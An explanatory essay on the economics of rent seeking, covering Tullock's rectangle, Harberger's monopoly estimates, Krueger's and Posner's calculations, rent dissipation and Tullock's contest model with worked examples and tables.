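# Rent seeking: the cost of competing for transfers, and its application to technology regulation

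## What a rent is and why competing for one is costly

Rent seeking is the use of time, money or talent to win a privilege, such as a monopoly, a licence or a favourable rule, rather than to produce something. Economists study it mainly within public choice, the field that treats voters, officials and lobbyists as people with interests of their own. Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in 2008) makes the central claim that when a government has a valuable privilege to give, people spend real resources competing for it, and that the usual measures of what monopolies and tariffs (taxes on imports) cost society leave out that spending.

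In economics, a rent is income beyond what it takes to keep a resource in its present use (Schmitz 2012, *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*). A taxi driver who would keep driving for $40,000 a year but earns $55,000 because the city issues few licences collects a rent of $15,000. Rare talent and good land also earn rents, but most of the rents that matter to the theory of rent seeking exist because a government has kept competitors out of a market.

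### The triangle and the rectangle

Suppose 100 million units of a good sell each year at $10 a unit, which is also the cost of making one, including an ordinary return on the maker's capital. The government then limits who may sell the good. The price rises to $11 and sales fall to 90 million units.

Buyers of those 90 million units now pay a dollar more for each, so $90 million a year moves from them to the sellers the rule protects. This is a transfer, which moves wealth from one party to another without changing the total. On a graph of price against quantity, it is a rectangle one dollar high and 90 million units wide.

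The other 10 million units are no longer sold. The people who used to buy them valued them at between $10 and $11 each, which is more than they cost to make, and now spend their money on something they like less. If demand falls along a straight line, the average loss is 50 cents a unit, or $5 million in all. Nobody receives that $5 million, which economists call the deadweight loss. On the graph, it forms a triangle beside the rectangle.

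The triangle is small here, about an eighteenth of the rectangle, because its size is half the price rise multiplied by the lost sales, and both are modest when the price rise is modest. If the price had risen to $12 and sales had dropped to 80 million, the triangle would have quadrupled to $20 million, while the rectangle would have grown only to $160 million. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, calculated the ratio for a range of cases. Where a 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 1%, a 10% price rise produces a triangle worth some 5% of the rectangle, and a 5% price rise produces one worth about 2.5%.

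### Why monopoly seemed to cost almost nothing

Until the late 1960s, economists generally counted the deadweight-loss triangle as the whole cost to society. They left out the money that passes from buyers to sellers because it stays in the economy. Whether the sellers ought to have it is a separate question about fairness.

Arnold Harberger, another American economist, estimated the triangles for American manufacturing. His *Monopoly and Resource Allocation* (1954, reprinted in 2009) starts from the profit rates of 73 industries, averaged over 1924 to 1928. He treated the average return on capital as normal. An industry that earned more was charging too much and producing too little, and he measured the overcharge by the industry's excess profit as a share of sales. To estimate lost sales, he assumed that a 1% price rise cuts sales by 1%. He then computed a triangle for each industry, added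 them up and scaled the sum to all of manufacturing.

Harberger estimated the loss from misallocation at $59 million a year, less than a tenth of 1% of national income. Correcting for patents and goodwill, which firms had recorded as capital, raised the figure to just over a tenth of 1%. Some of the misallocation came from ordinary economic change, and he put the part due to monopoly at no more than a thirteenth of 1%, or about $1.40 per American at 1950s prices. He wrote that he "was amazed at this result". He had chosen assumptions throughout that would make the loss look large, so the small estimate is hard to attribute to excessive caution. He left the effect of monopoly on the distribution of income to his colleagues.

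Later estimates were similarly small, for tariffs as well as monopolies. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock 2003) reprints a list, compiled by the economist Harvey Leibenstein in 1966, that puts the loss from tariffs at 0.05% of national product for the Common Market, 0.18% for Germany and at most 1% for the United Kingdom. By the time *The Social Costs of Monopoly Power* (Cowling and Mueller 1978) appeared, the belief that losses from monopoly were insignificant was part of the conventional wisdom, though critics had attacked Harberger's position almost from the start.

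This was awkward for a profession that had spent decades denouncing monopolies and tariffs. Some economists accepted the low estimates. Villard (1957), in *The Social Cost of Corporate Monopoly Profits*, added the harm from unequal incomes to Harberger's loss and still found the total insignificant. Others doubted the tools used to produce the estimates. Robert Mundell warned in 1962 that unless economists re-examined those tools, "someone will inevitably draw the conclusion that economics has ceased to be important". Tullock quoted the warning at the opening of his 1967 paper and added that, judging from his conversations with graduate students, some younger economists already thought tariffs and monopolies did not matter much. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, says that with gains that small, free trade and deregulation were hardly worth the effort of studying.

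Leibenstein argued that firms sheltered from competition stop trying hard and let their costs drift upward, so the loss occurs inside the firm, where Harberger's method could not detect it. Tullock was not persuaded, because owners keep any money they save whether or not their firm is sheltered, and so have a reason to control costs. His paper began as a short comment on Leibenstein and offered a different account of where the money went.

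Leibenstein may have been more right than Tullock allowed. Schmitz reports that when foreign competition ended monopolies in American iron ore and cement in the 1980s, labour productivity doubled within a few years. He puts the earlier waste at about a fifth of the industries' value added, and blames work rules through which owners and workers had divided the monopoly's gains. The waste looks more like the result of a fight over rents inside the firm than of laziness. Still, Tullock's account is not the only explanation for how monopoly could cause losses much larger than Harberger's tiny triangles.

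### Tariffs, monopolies and theft

A tariff makes imports more expensive, which lets domestic producers raise their prices too. The textbook analysis counted two losses, drawn as triangles on a supply and demand diagram. One comes from the purchases that buyers give up, and the other from the goods that domestic producers now make at more than the world price. The analysis treated the rest of what buyers lose as a transfer, partly to those producers and partly to the treasury as tax revenue. Tullock objected that producers invest in getting tariffs, and the people who would pay may invest in stopping them. The staff, offices and hours that both sides use could have produced something else, and the triangles leave out that loss.

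The same reasoning applies to monopolies, where it also offers a solution to Harberger's puzzle. Tullock's later account describes a firm in fierce competition that earns roughly nothing above its normal return. Without rivals, it would earn a monopoly profit of $100. If it can force them out by spending $99, it will do so, and proper accounts will then show a profit of $1. Similarly, if the protected sellers of the good that now sells at $11 spent $80 million to win their rule, their books show a gain of $10 million on $90 million of extra revenue. An economist who looks for monopoly in profit rates, as Harberger did, will therefore find very little of it.

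This argument is clever, but it depends heavily on the $99 figure. The example doesn't explain why driving out the rivals should cost $99 rather than $9. At $9, the firm would still make the investment, its accounts would show a large monopoly profit, and most of the $100 would be a transfer after all.

Theft is the clearest of the three cases, although it seems out of place beside tariffs and monopolies, and a referee at the *American Economic Review* told Tullock to take it out. It is clearest because it involves no deadweight-loss triangle. If a thief takes ten dollars, the thief gains exactly what the victim loses, so theft costs society nothing under the old accounting.

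That conclusion is wrong, as Econlib's encyclopedia entry on crime explains. If stealing pays better than washing dishes or waiting on tables, some people will leave those jobs to steal. Victims respond with locks, bars, alarms and guard dogs. Thieves buy tools and spend their evenings watching houses, and taxpayers hire police. The stolen money only changes hands, but the time and equipment spent on stealing and preventing theft are lost to other uses. Posner, who takes the comparison from Tullock, adds that if a thief carries off three radios and breaks one on the way out, the broken radio corresponds to the deadweight loss. That loss is real, but it is a minor part of a city's total loss from burglary.

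Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, stress that thieves use up time and resources on planning before anyone knows which of them will succeed. The transfer that follows leaves total income unchanged, but those resources are already gone. The same is true of contests for privileges. If five firms each pay a team of lawyers for a year to become the one licensed seller, four of them end up with nothing, and all five teams' time is lost, even if the government then decides not to issue a licence. Counting only the winner's spending therefore misses part of the cost, and possibly most of it.

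Tollison reasonably points out that a lock is a sensible purchase in a town with burglars, because it protects property and people produce more when they can keep what they make. He would count the lock as waste only if some feasible change, such as more honest neighbours, could free the steel and labour for a better use. Theft is still costly, but the size of the cost depends on the realistic alternative, which may not be a world without thieves.

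The *American Economic Review* rejected Tullock's paper as wrong, the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected it because its ideas were already well known, and the *Southern Economic Journal* also rejected it as wrong. The *Western Economic Journal*, which was new and obscure, accepted it and added "Theft" to the title, but hardly anyone responded. In 1974 the *American Economic Review* published a paper by Anne Krueger on the competition for import licences in India and Turkey. Krueger, who apparently had not seen Tullock's paper, made essentially the same argument and named the activity "rent seeking".

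### Seeking profits and seeking rents

The pursuit of extra profit can benefit buyers. Suppose no rule exists and the sellers in the example can charge $11 for a while, perhaps because demand has jumped. The extra dollar attracts competitors, who build plants and hire workers. Output rises, and the price falls back toward $10. The newcomers were after the same $90 million, but they pursued it by making more of the good, which lowered the price for buyers.

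Under the rule, a firm that wants a share of the $90 million cannot get it by producing more cheaply, because it is not allowed to sell. It has to get the rule changed or become one of the protected sellers, and its spending on either adds nothing to output. Tollison credits the distinction between profit seeking and rent seeking to James Buchanan, Tullock's longtime co-author.

Rents also exist outside government. Hillman and Long find them in universities, for instance, where academics cultivate deans and journal editors. But Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* argues that the theory fits privileges from government better than private attempts to monopolize a market, because private attempts often increase competition.

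A bribe is itself a transfer, as Tollison points out, because the official gains the money that the firm loses. The waste is the real resources used in competing for the rent, such as the hours of lawyers and lobbyists who could have been doing something else.

### How much of the rectangle is lost?

People in the field often call the rectangle the Tullock rectangle because it is what the contestants compete for. The prize is the rectangle's value to whoever wins it. Rent dissipation means using up that value in the competition, and the dissipation rate is the contestants' total spending divided by the prize.

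If the $11 rule lasts a single year, the prize is $90 million. If nobody spends anything to win it, the rule costs society only the triangle, $5 million. If the contestants together spend $45 million, the dissipation rate is one half and the cost is $50 million. If they spend the full $90 million, the cost is $95 million, nineteen times the cost under Harberger's method.

Tullock showed that the rectangle can turn into waste, but the force of his argument depends on how much of it does, which he did not show. Hillman and Long note that the early papers, including his, assumed that all of it does. They also note that the resources people use in these contests are mostly hard to observe.

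## How competition can use up a whole rent

When anyone may compete for a privilege, a condition economists call free entry, people keep joining as long as they expect to gain. If the contestants are all alike, entry stops when their combined spending roughly equals the value of the prize, so the whole Tullock rectangle becomes a cost. Anne Krueger and Richard Posner developed this argument in the mid-1970s and used it to estimate how much entire economies might be losing.

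### Three ways to give out import licences

Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, studied governments that limit the quantity of imports and require importers to hold a licence. A licence is worth money because its holder can buy at the world price and sell at the higher price that scarcity produces at home. Economists already knew that licensing uses up resources through paperwork, businesspeople's time and officials' salaries. Krueger added the resources that people use up in competing for licences. The amount depends on how the government decides who gets them.

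Some governments gave factories licences to import materials and parts in proportion to their capacity. An owner could therefore gain by installing more machines, even when existing ones stood idle for lack of imported parts. Suppose two identical firms share 100 licences and one of them doubles its plant. Its share rises from 50 licences to about 67. If the other firm then doubles its plant too, each gets 50 licences again, and the country has twice the machinery but no more parts. Krueger expected idle capacity to be greatest in the industries with the largest rents and, within an industry, among the most efficient firms, because they earn more from each investment.

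Turkey ran a system like this in the late 1960s, which Krueger (1974) described in more detail in *Microeconomic Effects of the Trade Regime*. The quota more or less fixed the output of firms that depended on imported parts, so a low-cost firm could not grow by taking customers from a high-cost one. Officials generally turned down expansion in industries with spare capacity. When they did allow it, they tried to be fair by dividing the licences for importing machinery in proportion to the applications. Every firm therefore had a reason to apply, since a firm that held back would probably lose part of its share of imported materials.

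For consumer goods, governments often divided the licences among all the wholesalers who applied. Anyone could set up as a wholesaler, so too many did, and each received less than it could efficiently handle. The wholesalers earned only an ordinary return, and fewer, larger firms could have distributed the same goods with less labour and equipment.

In other cases, officials decided for themselves who should get a licence. Businesspeople then travelled to the capital or moved their firms there. Some paid bribes, hired officials' relatives or gave the officials jobs when they retired.

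Lobbying matters only when officials choose who gets the rent. A manufacturer who builds an unnecessary workshop, or a shopkeeper who opens an undersized import business, is responding to existing rules. Krueger thought that most such people don't see themselves as rent seekers, and that firms seldom specialize in rent seeking. Much of the waste would therefore appear in the accounts as ordinary investment or wages.

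### From licences to a national loss

Krueger's model describes a small country that grows food and exports some of it to pay for imported consumer goods. Labour is the only resource that can move between uses. People can farm or work in distribution, which means exporting the food and bringing the imports to market. Each additional farm worker adds less food than the one before. Under free trade, people move between the two jobs until both pay the same.

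The government then limits imports. The price of imported goods rises, and the people who still distribute them earn more than farmers. If nobody can compete for these better-paid jobs, the limit has the same effect as a tariff that reduces imports by the same amount, except that the extra money goes to distributors instead of the treasury. Krueger next lets people leave farming to try for a licence. They do so until the average pay across distributors and licence seekers falls to what a farmer earns.

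Suppose a farmer earns $10 a day and it takes 1,000 people to distribute the permitted imports. They would stay in the trade for a total of $10,000 a day, but the import limit lets them collect $15,000, so the rent is $5,000. If the farm wage and the price of imports hold steady, 500 people will leave farming to seek licences, because $15,000 shared among 1,500 people is $10 each. The country imports no more, but it loses the food those 500 people would have grown, worth $5,000 a day, which is equal to the whole rent.

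The same result holds in general. If the farm wage is w, and there are D distributors and S unsuccessful licence seekers, people stop moving when distributors' total takings equal w × (D + S). Distributors need w × D to stay in the trade, so the rent, which is whatever they take above that, is w × S. This is also the value of what the seekers would have produced on farms. The total cost of the import limit is therefore the cost of the equivalent tariff plus the value of the rents.

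Krueger points out that any competition that draws labour out of farming makes the country poorer than the equivalent tariff would. It is much less certain that the loss equals the whole rent. For that to happen, people must keep leaving farming until average pay is equal inside and outside it, and they must care only about average pay, not the risk of ending up with nothing. Even then, the rent somewhat overstates the food the country could recover, because each worker who returns to farming adds less than the last.

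The model also reverses some familiar advice about trade. When importers compete for licences, a quota does the most harm if buyers hardly cut back as the price rises, because the price then rises further and the larger rent draws more people into the competition. By contrast, a tariff ordinarily does little harm with such buyers, since few trades disappear. Giving all the licences to one importer can leave the country with more real income than letting many compete for them. Even a complete ban on a product can be better than a quota, since it leaves no licences to compete for.

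Krueger acknowledged that these policies were unattractive. A government that closes the competition is openly choosing favourites, though leaving it open may spread the income more evenly but with more wasted effort. She also worried that voters who see wealth going to the well-connected will lose faith in markets and ask for more controls, which would create more rents.

### What the figures for India and Turkey measure

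Krueger estimated the value of rents in two countries to show that they were large enough to matter. She put the total for India in 1964 at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of national income. Import licences made up about 10.3 billion of it. An official committee on corruption had said that licences were worth between 100% and 500% of their face value, but Krueger cautiously used 75% of the value of imports. At 100%, the total would have been about 9% of national income. Another 3 billion came from goods under price or distribution controls, such as steel, cement and cars. Public investment, rationed bank credit and the railways accounted for the rest. She left out licences to invest, which were probably valuable too, because she had no sound way to price them.

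For Turkey in 1968, Krueger had prices for a sample of goods that covered about a tenth of imports. These goods were worth 547 million lira at the border, cost importers 1,443 million after duties, taxes and landing charges, and were worth 3,568 million at wholesale. Krueger allowed for a 50% wholesale markup to cover storage, transport and other normal costs. That left 1,404 million lira as the value of the import licences, about 2.6 times the value of the goods at the border. Recorded imports were 6% of national income, so if the sample was typical, the rents came to about 15% of gross national product (GNP).

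The Turkish figure depends heavily on the markup wholesalers needed to cover their normal costs. If they had needed 100%, the same prices would imply rents of about 7.5% of GNP, which is still very large. Krueger called both estimates rough.

Krueger's figures of 7.3% and 15% measure the value of the rents, not the resources wasted in competing for them, although Tollison reports the Indian figure as the share of GNP "wasted in rent seeking". She wrote that one could read the value of the rents as a loss "if one believes that there is competition for the rents", and she thought the extent of that competition difficult or impossible to observe. As Econlib notes, she did not estimate what percentage of the rents people used up in pursuing them. Some of the Indian total consists of money that had already changed hands, such as commissions on railway purchases and unofficial fees for loading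 wagons. Both figures therefore come from data on prices and payments, while the inference that the rents were wasted comes entirely from the model.

### Posner's calculation for the United States

Posner, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, made two assumptions to treat the whole rectangle as a cost. The first is that trying to become a monopolist is a competitive business, so firms expect no profit from it. They keep spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar to the expected value of the monopoly. The second is that the cost of trying stays constant, so a rush for monopolies does not drive up the price of inputs such as lawyers. If it did, part of the spending would be a transfer to people with scarce skills.

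Posner gave the example of ten firms with equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million. If none of them minds risk, each will spend $100,000, and together they will spend the full value of the prize. The winner looks very profitable because it paid $100,000 for something worth ten times as much. The other $900,000 went into failed lobbying campaigns and rejected applications, and Posner thought this could explain why the cost had mostly escaped notice.

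Under these assumptions, anyone who knows the size of the triangle can work out the size of the rectangle. Let p be the price rise as a proportion of the competitive price, and let e be the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in sales for each 1% rise in price. If demand falls along a straight line, the triangle divided by the rectangle is ep / [2(1 − ep)]. For small price rises, this is roughly ep / 2. In the earlier example, the price rose from $10 to $11, so p was 0.1, and e was 1. The exact ratio is therefore one eighteenth, and the approximation is one twentieth.

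Posner applied this method to Harberger's estimate in his 1974 working paper. Harberger's figures implied an average price rise of about 6% and a demand elasticity of 1, so the triangle was about 3% of the rectangle. If the triangles came to 0.1% of GNP, the rectangles came to about 3.3%, and the total cost was 3.4% of GNP, or about $40 billion a year at the time. A similar study by David Schwartzman also put the triangles at about 0.1% of GNP, but with a larger price rise and more elastic demand, so the rectangles were smaller and the total was 1.8%.

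After these calculations, Posner said that neither estimate could be taken seriously. Harberger and Schwartzman had both inferred the overcharge from high profits, which disappear from the accounts when a firm pays nearly as much for its monopoly as it is worth, as in Tullock's $99 example. But Posner's own ten-firm example weakens this objection, because the winner there earns a windfall. He acknowledged this, and said that high profits might help to identify monopolies even if they could not be used to measure the overcharge.

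He preferred to start from studies of prices, and he looked for them in industries where regulators limited entry or price competition. The table gives five of his cases, assuming that each industry charged its most profitable price. The working paper's costs are too low because its formula subtracts the triangle from the rectangle instead of adding it. For airlines, a price 66% above the competitive level makes the rectangle 40% of revenue and the triangle 20%, so the total cost should be 60%, but the paper gives 20%.

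| Industry | Price rise attributed to regulation | Cost printed by Posner (share of revenue) | Cost with the triangle added (share of revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 34% | 13% | 38% |
| Milk | 11% | 5% | 15% |
| Trucking | 62% | 19% | 57% |
| Oil | 65% | 20% | 59% |
| Airlines | 66% | 20% | 60% |

To estimate a national total, Posner used an average cost of about 20% of revenue. Industries with these kinds of controls produced about 17% of GNP, and he assumed that half of their output came from markets like those he had studied. This put the cost of regulation at 1.7% of GNP, compared with 0.6% for monopoly in manufacturing and mining. With the corrected costs in the table, which average 46%, the estimate for regulation would be nearly 4%. In the abstract of the article he published in 1975, Posner called his estimates "highly tentative" and concluded that public regulation was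 probably a larger source of social costs than private monopoly. Tollison gives the article's figure for regulation as up to 3% of GNP.

The correction strengthens Posner's ranking but does not show that the rectangles were wasted. His best evidence of waste came from the airlines, which could not undercut one another's fares and so competed by offering better service. He judged from their accounts and share prices that they earned no more than a normal return, so spending on service had evidently used up the rent. But passengers benefited from some of that spending, and Posner conceded that the cost was not all pure waste.

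### Bribes and the competition for office

Krueger and Posner both argued that bribery does not avoid the waste, even though a bribe is itself a transfer, because bribes make the official's job valuable and people will compete for the job instead.

Suppose a customs post pays $20,000 a year in salary and $30,000 in bribes, and the people qualified for it could earn $25,000 elsewhere. The post then carries a rent of $25,000 a year. If it requires a degree, more people will take degrees in the hope of getting it, and some will stay unemployed while they wait for a vacancy. Krueger's argument requires only that the prospect of such an income leads other people to spend time and money trying to get in. It holds even if some officials are honest, and even if officials would stay in their jobs without the bribes.

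This works only where effort helps people get the job. If a minister gives the posts to cousins, outsiders have little reason to try. If the minister sells them, the bribes pass up to the minister, and whether they turn into waste depends on how people become ministers. Years spent on a degree are not entirely wasted if the graduates learned something useful. Bribes probably cause some waste indirectly, but neither Krueger nor Posner had evidence that it comes close to the full amount of the bribes.

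### What the resources would otherwise have produced

Even good economists have counted the lost output from rent seeking twice. Cowen and Tabarrok, in *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking*, give the example of a thief who steals $40,000 a year and could earn the same as a plumber. Tullock argued in 1989 that society loses both the effort spent stealing and the plumbing not done, or $80,000 in all. But the effort is a loss only because it could have gone into plumbing. If the thief becomes a plumber, the victims keep their $40,000, and the customers pay $40,000 for work worth that much to them. Society gains $40,000, the amount the thief used to steal.

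Cowen and Tabarrok then argue that the true cost is higher than this when rent seeking is widespread. If many thieves become plumbers, the price of plumbing falls and customers gain. Cowen and Tabarrok add this gain to the value of the stolen goods. They conclude that people who judge rent seeking one small industry at a time will tolerate too much of it.

This seems to be a mistake, because much of what customers gain from lower prices comes out of plumbers' pay. Suppose 100 thieves each steal $40,000, and plumbers' pay drops from $40,000 to $36,000 when all the thieves become plumbers. The first newcomer's work is worth nearly $40,000 to customers and the last one's about $36,000, so the additional plumbing is worth roughly $3.8 million, less than the $4 million the thieves used to take. Krueger's adjustment goes in the same direction, since each returning farmer adds less food than the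 last.

The resources may also have been doing little good, or even harm, in their previous use. Cowen and Tabarrok mention the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, who showed that rent seeking can make a country better off if it draws resources out of harmful uses. Krueger's work on Turkey suggests that this could happen in practice. Nylon textiles and two kinds of fertilizer were among the products whose inputs cost more in foreign currency than the finished goods were worth. If people had left those factories to queue for import licences, Turkey would probably have been no worse off.

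### Why the spending may stop short

In 1985 Franklin Fisher, an economist at MIT, objected to Posner's argument, saying that a rent need not attract spending of equal value. Sensible contestants will not spend more between them than the prize is worth, but something has to push their spending that high. Posner relied on open competition to do so, writing that anyone can apply for a patent or a television licence, or campaign for a minimum-wage law.

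Rogerson (1979) showed in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation: A Game Theoretic Analysis* that, even when anyone can compete, part of the rent survives if some firms can organize more cheaply than others or if the current holder of a franchise has an advantage at the next hearing. Suppose a franchise is worth $1 million and taking part in the hearing costs each firm $100,000. The current holder has a 30% chance of keeping the franchise, and seven outsiders have a 10% chance each. Each outsider expects to break even, and an eighth would probably lose money, so entry stops. The eight firms spend $800,000 in total, which leaves the current holder with an expected profit of $200,000.

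Some rents attract little spending because money can't buy what the contestant needs. Posner's example is a labour union that keeps wages high and admits only white workers or members' sons. Under the theory, this wastes less than open competition for membership, because outsiders have nothing useful to spend money on. It is also unjust, so a low dissipation rate doesn't show that a system is good.

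If some of the rent survives, Posner was also wrong to conclude so readily that monopoly has no significant effect on the distribution of wealth. He reasoned that firms spend what they take from consumers on becoming monopolists, so their shareholders end up no richer. But the franchise holder in the example ends up richer, and, as Tollison points out, so may lawyers whose rare skills are in demand at hearings.

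Tollison compares full dissipation to the economist's model of perfect competition, a useful starting point that few real markets match. He thinks contestants usually spend less than the prize is worth, and he notes that researchers like to assume full dissipation partly because they can then measure a rectangle without finding out what anyone spent. In *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs*, del Rosal (2019) reviewed attempts to estimate the cost and found that the studies that examine the assumption put dissipation far below 100%.

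The argument is incomplete even when every contestant is identical, as in Posner's example of ten firms. If each firm spent $50,000 instead of $100,000, each would still have a one-in-ten chance of winning, and their combined spending would use up only half the prize. Whether they would stay at $50,000 depends on how much a firm improves its chances by spending a little more than the rest. Tullock took up this problem in his later contest model.

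## Tullock's contest model

Suppose Posner's ten firms have each spent $50,000 on the $1 million monopoly, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A firm that spends another $1,000 raises its chance from 10% to about 10.18%, which is worth roughly $1,800. Its rivals can make the same calculation, so they all spend more. Once each firm has spent $90,000, the added chance from another $1,000 is worth just under $1,000, so no firm gains by spending more. Together the firms have then spent $900,000, which leaves a tenth of the prize as their combined net gain.

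Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted in 2001) introduced the model behind this calculation, in which the dissipation rate depends on how many people compete and how strongly their spending affects the result. Tullock wrote that "the reality is much more complicated" in response to most of his colleagues, who assumed that competition uses up the whole rent.

### A lottery in which money buys tickets

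One of Tullock's later papers on the model, collected in *The Rent-Seeking Society* (Tullock 2005), describes it as a true lottery. Rent seekers buy as many tickets as they like, and the holder of the ticket drawn from a hat wins the prize. Someone with 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30% chance. In a contest for a privilege, the tickets stand for lawyers' hours, trips to the capital and other resources that the contestants use up, whereas the money spent on ordinary raffle tickets is only transferred to the organizer.

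A contest success function is a formula that turns the contestants' efforts into their chances of winning. In Tullock's version, contestant i's chance is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

where xᵢ is what contestant i spends, n is the number of contestants, and r is the decisiveness of the contest. Everyone pays whether they win or lose, so contestant i's expected profit is pᵢV − xᵢ, where V is the value of the prize. In the basic model, the contestants are identical, choose their spending without seeing what the others choose, and care only about how much they gain or lose on average.

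When r is 1, each dollar buys one ticket, and someone who spends twice as much as a single rival wins two times in three. When r is 2, the same person wins four times in five, and when r is 0.5, only about 59% of the time. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Contest Functions*, describe contests with a low r as noisy. As r approaches zero, the result approaches pure luck. Tullock recalled in *The reluctant gamesperson* (1995) that he used an exponent because he wanted a formula with economies of scale, and this was the textbook way to get one.

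### What each contestant spends

Suppose r is 1 and the contestants have bought T one-dollar tickets. Each ticket then carries an expected prize of V/T. One more ticket is worth less than that to its buyer because it lowers the odds on the tickets the buyer already holds. For a buyer who holds a share s of all the tickets, the gain is (V/T) × (1 − s). Contestants stop buying when this gain falls to a dollar. With n identical contestants, s is 1/n, so total spending T is V(n − 1)/n.

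For other values of r, let one contestant spend x while each rival spends y. The contestant's chance of winning is xʳ / [xʳ + (n − 1)yʳ], and an extra dollar raises it by

r(n − 1)xʳ⁻¹yʳ / [xʳ + (n − 1)yʳ]²

In a symmetric equilibrium, everyone spends the same amount and nobody can gain by changing that amount alone. Setting y equal to x reduces the expression to r(n − 1)/(n²x). The last dollar must bring in exactly a dollar of expected prize, so V times this expression equals 1, and each contestant spends

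x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Together, the n contestants spend r(n − 1)V/n, so the dissipation rate is r(n − 1)/n. For a prize of $100 million and r = 1, the results are as follows.

| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 5 | $16 million | $80 million | $4 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $1 million |

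Posner had reasoned that firms keep spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar to the expected value of the monopoly. That is true in every row of the table, yet the contestants together always spend less than the prize is worth. With two contestants, each spends $25 million for a 50% chance of winning, which is worth $50 million. The last dollar adds only a dollar to the contestant's expected winnings, but the earlier dollars added more. Tullock put this in terms of costs, writing that average cost and marginal cost are not necessarily the same.

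Total spending depends on how decisive spending is, measured by r, as well as on the number of contestants. If two contestants compete for the $100 million and r is 0.5, each spends $12.5 million, and together they spend a quarter of the prize's value. If r is 2, each spends $50 million, and together they spend its full value. Each contestant has an even chance of winning in both cases, so the extra $75 million doesn't affect who is likely to get the privilege.

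### When the formula predicts a loss for everyone

If r is 3, the formula has each of the two contestants spend $75 million for a half chance at $100 million, so each expects to lose $25 million and would do better not to compete. Tullock's paper included numerical examples like this, in which total spending exceeds the prize. Hillman and Samet (1987) note in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* that Tullock recognized these examples could not be equilibria.

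This does not show up in the derivation because the derivation compares each level of spending only with slightly higher and lower ones. At $75 million, a contestant would be worse off spending slightly more or less, but would save $25 million by dropping out.

Each contestant's expected profit is its share of the prize minus its spending, or V(n + r − nr)/n², an expression that also appears in Corcoran's 1984 paper on long-run rent seeking (reprinted in 2001). This profit falls to zero when r equals n/(n − 1), and the formula stops working above that limit. The limit is 2 for two contestants, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten, so when there are many contestants, even slight economies of scale are enough to make the formula fail. At the limit, the contestants' total spending equals the value of the prize, so it never exceeds that value where the formula describes a real equilibrium.

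Above the limit, it is hard to say what sensible people would do. *Crowding-out in Productive and Redistributive Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2006) explains the difficulty. If everyone takes part, they all expect to lose money, so they should stay out. But if everyone stays out, one person can enter and win the whole prize for almost nothing. That outcome isn't stable either, because when r is 3, a rival who spends $2 against the first entrant's $1 wins eight times in nine.

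Tullock considered this a real paradox and found it unpleasant, since he generally believed that markets work well. The same problem seemed to arise wherever people invest to get ahead of one another, including when firms build new factories. According to the publisher's description of *Efficient Rent-Seeking* (2001), a later collection on the debate, the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected his paper on the grounds that the economy could not be that chaotic, though the referee could not find the mistake. Tullock published it in a book he edited with Buchanan and Tollison, then spent years criticizing other people's solutions in papers such as *Back to the Bog* and *Still Somewhat Muddy*.

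The paradox is probably less serious than Tullock thought. It rules out an equilibrium in which identical contestants all enter and spend the same fixed amount, but some of them may stay out, or they may behave unpredictably.

### Letting contestants enter and leave

Tullock's formula fixes the number of contestants, but in many real contests people can join or leave. *Long-run equilibrium and total expenditures in rent-seeking* (Corcoran, 1984) models a contest that people join until nobody expects a profit. With r = 1.5, three people join and each spends a third of the prize. With r = 1.25, five join and each spends a fifth. Total spending equals the prize in both cases, because fewer people join when a higher r makes the contest more decisive.

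Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985), in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, independently reached several of the same conclusions and added that this result makes sense only when r is between 1 and 2. Above 2, even two contestants would lose money. At 1 or below, everyone who joins expects some profit, however many others have joined. Corcoran and Karels (1985), in *Efficient rents 1 rent-seeking behavior in the long-run*, report that Tullock had noted that total spending in contests with r at or below 1 is always less than the prize. With r = 0.5, total spending approaches half the prize as the number of contestants grows.

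A fixed cost of entry can close this gap. Suppose r is 1 and it costs $1 million to prepare an application for the $100 million prize. With ten contestants, each expects a profit of $1 million before that cost, so the tenth just breaks even and no one else enters. The ten spend $90 million on lobbying and $10 million on applications, which together equal the whole prize. Posner's conclusion can therefore hold even though each contestant spends less on lobbying than its chance of winning is worth.

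Dissipation is not always this exact, because the number of contestants must be a whole number. When r is 1.4, three contestants spend about $93 million, and if a fourth joined, each would expect to lose money.

It is also unclear how the right number of people would enter if they all decide at once. Higgins and his co-authors started with a fixed pool of potential contestants, each of whom decides at random whether to pay a preliminary cost that they cannot recover. They enter just often enough that everyone's expected profit is zero. If too many enter, some drop out and lose what they have paid. On average the contestants spend as much as the rent is worth, although any particular contest may attract too many people or too few.

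This solution requires contestants to know a great deal about one another, as Higgins and colleagues admitted. They mentioned the economist Frank Knight's example of the California gold rush, in which people overinvested because nobody could tell how many others would stake claims. Competition for a newly created privilege may be more like a gold rush than a contest among familiar rivals.

### Leaving the decision to chance

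A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random among several actions. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues use one to solve the paradox for contests that require contestants to spend a minimum amount. Contestants first decide whether to enter, without seeing what the others do, and those who enter then choose how much to spend. The prize goes unclaimed if nobody enters.

In the troublesome case of two contestants with r = 3, suppose the minimum outlay is $30 million. In their model, each contestant enters 80% of the time and spends $60 million when it enters. An entrant wins the full $100 million if its rival stays out, which happens 20% of the time, and otherwise has an even chance of winning. Its expected prize is therefore $20 million plus $40 million, which equals its spending. Entering and staying out both yield zero on average, so neither contestant can gain by changing plans.

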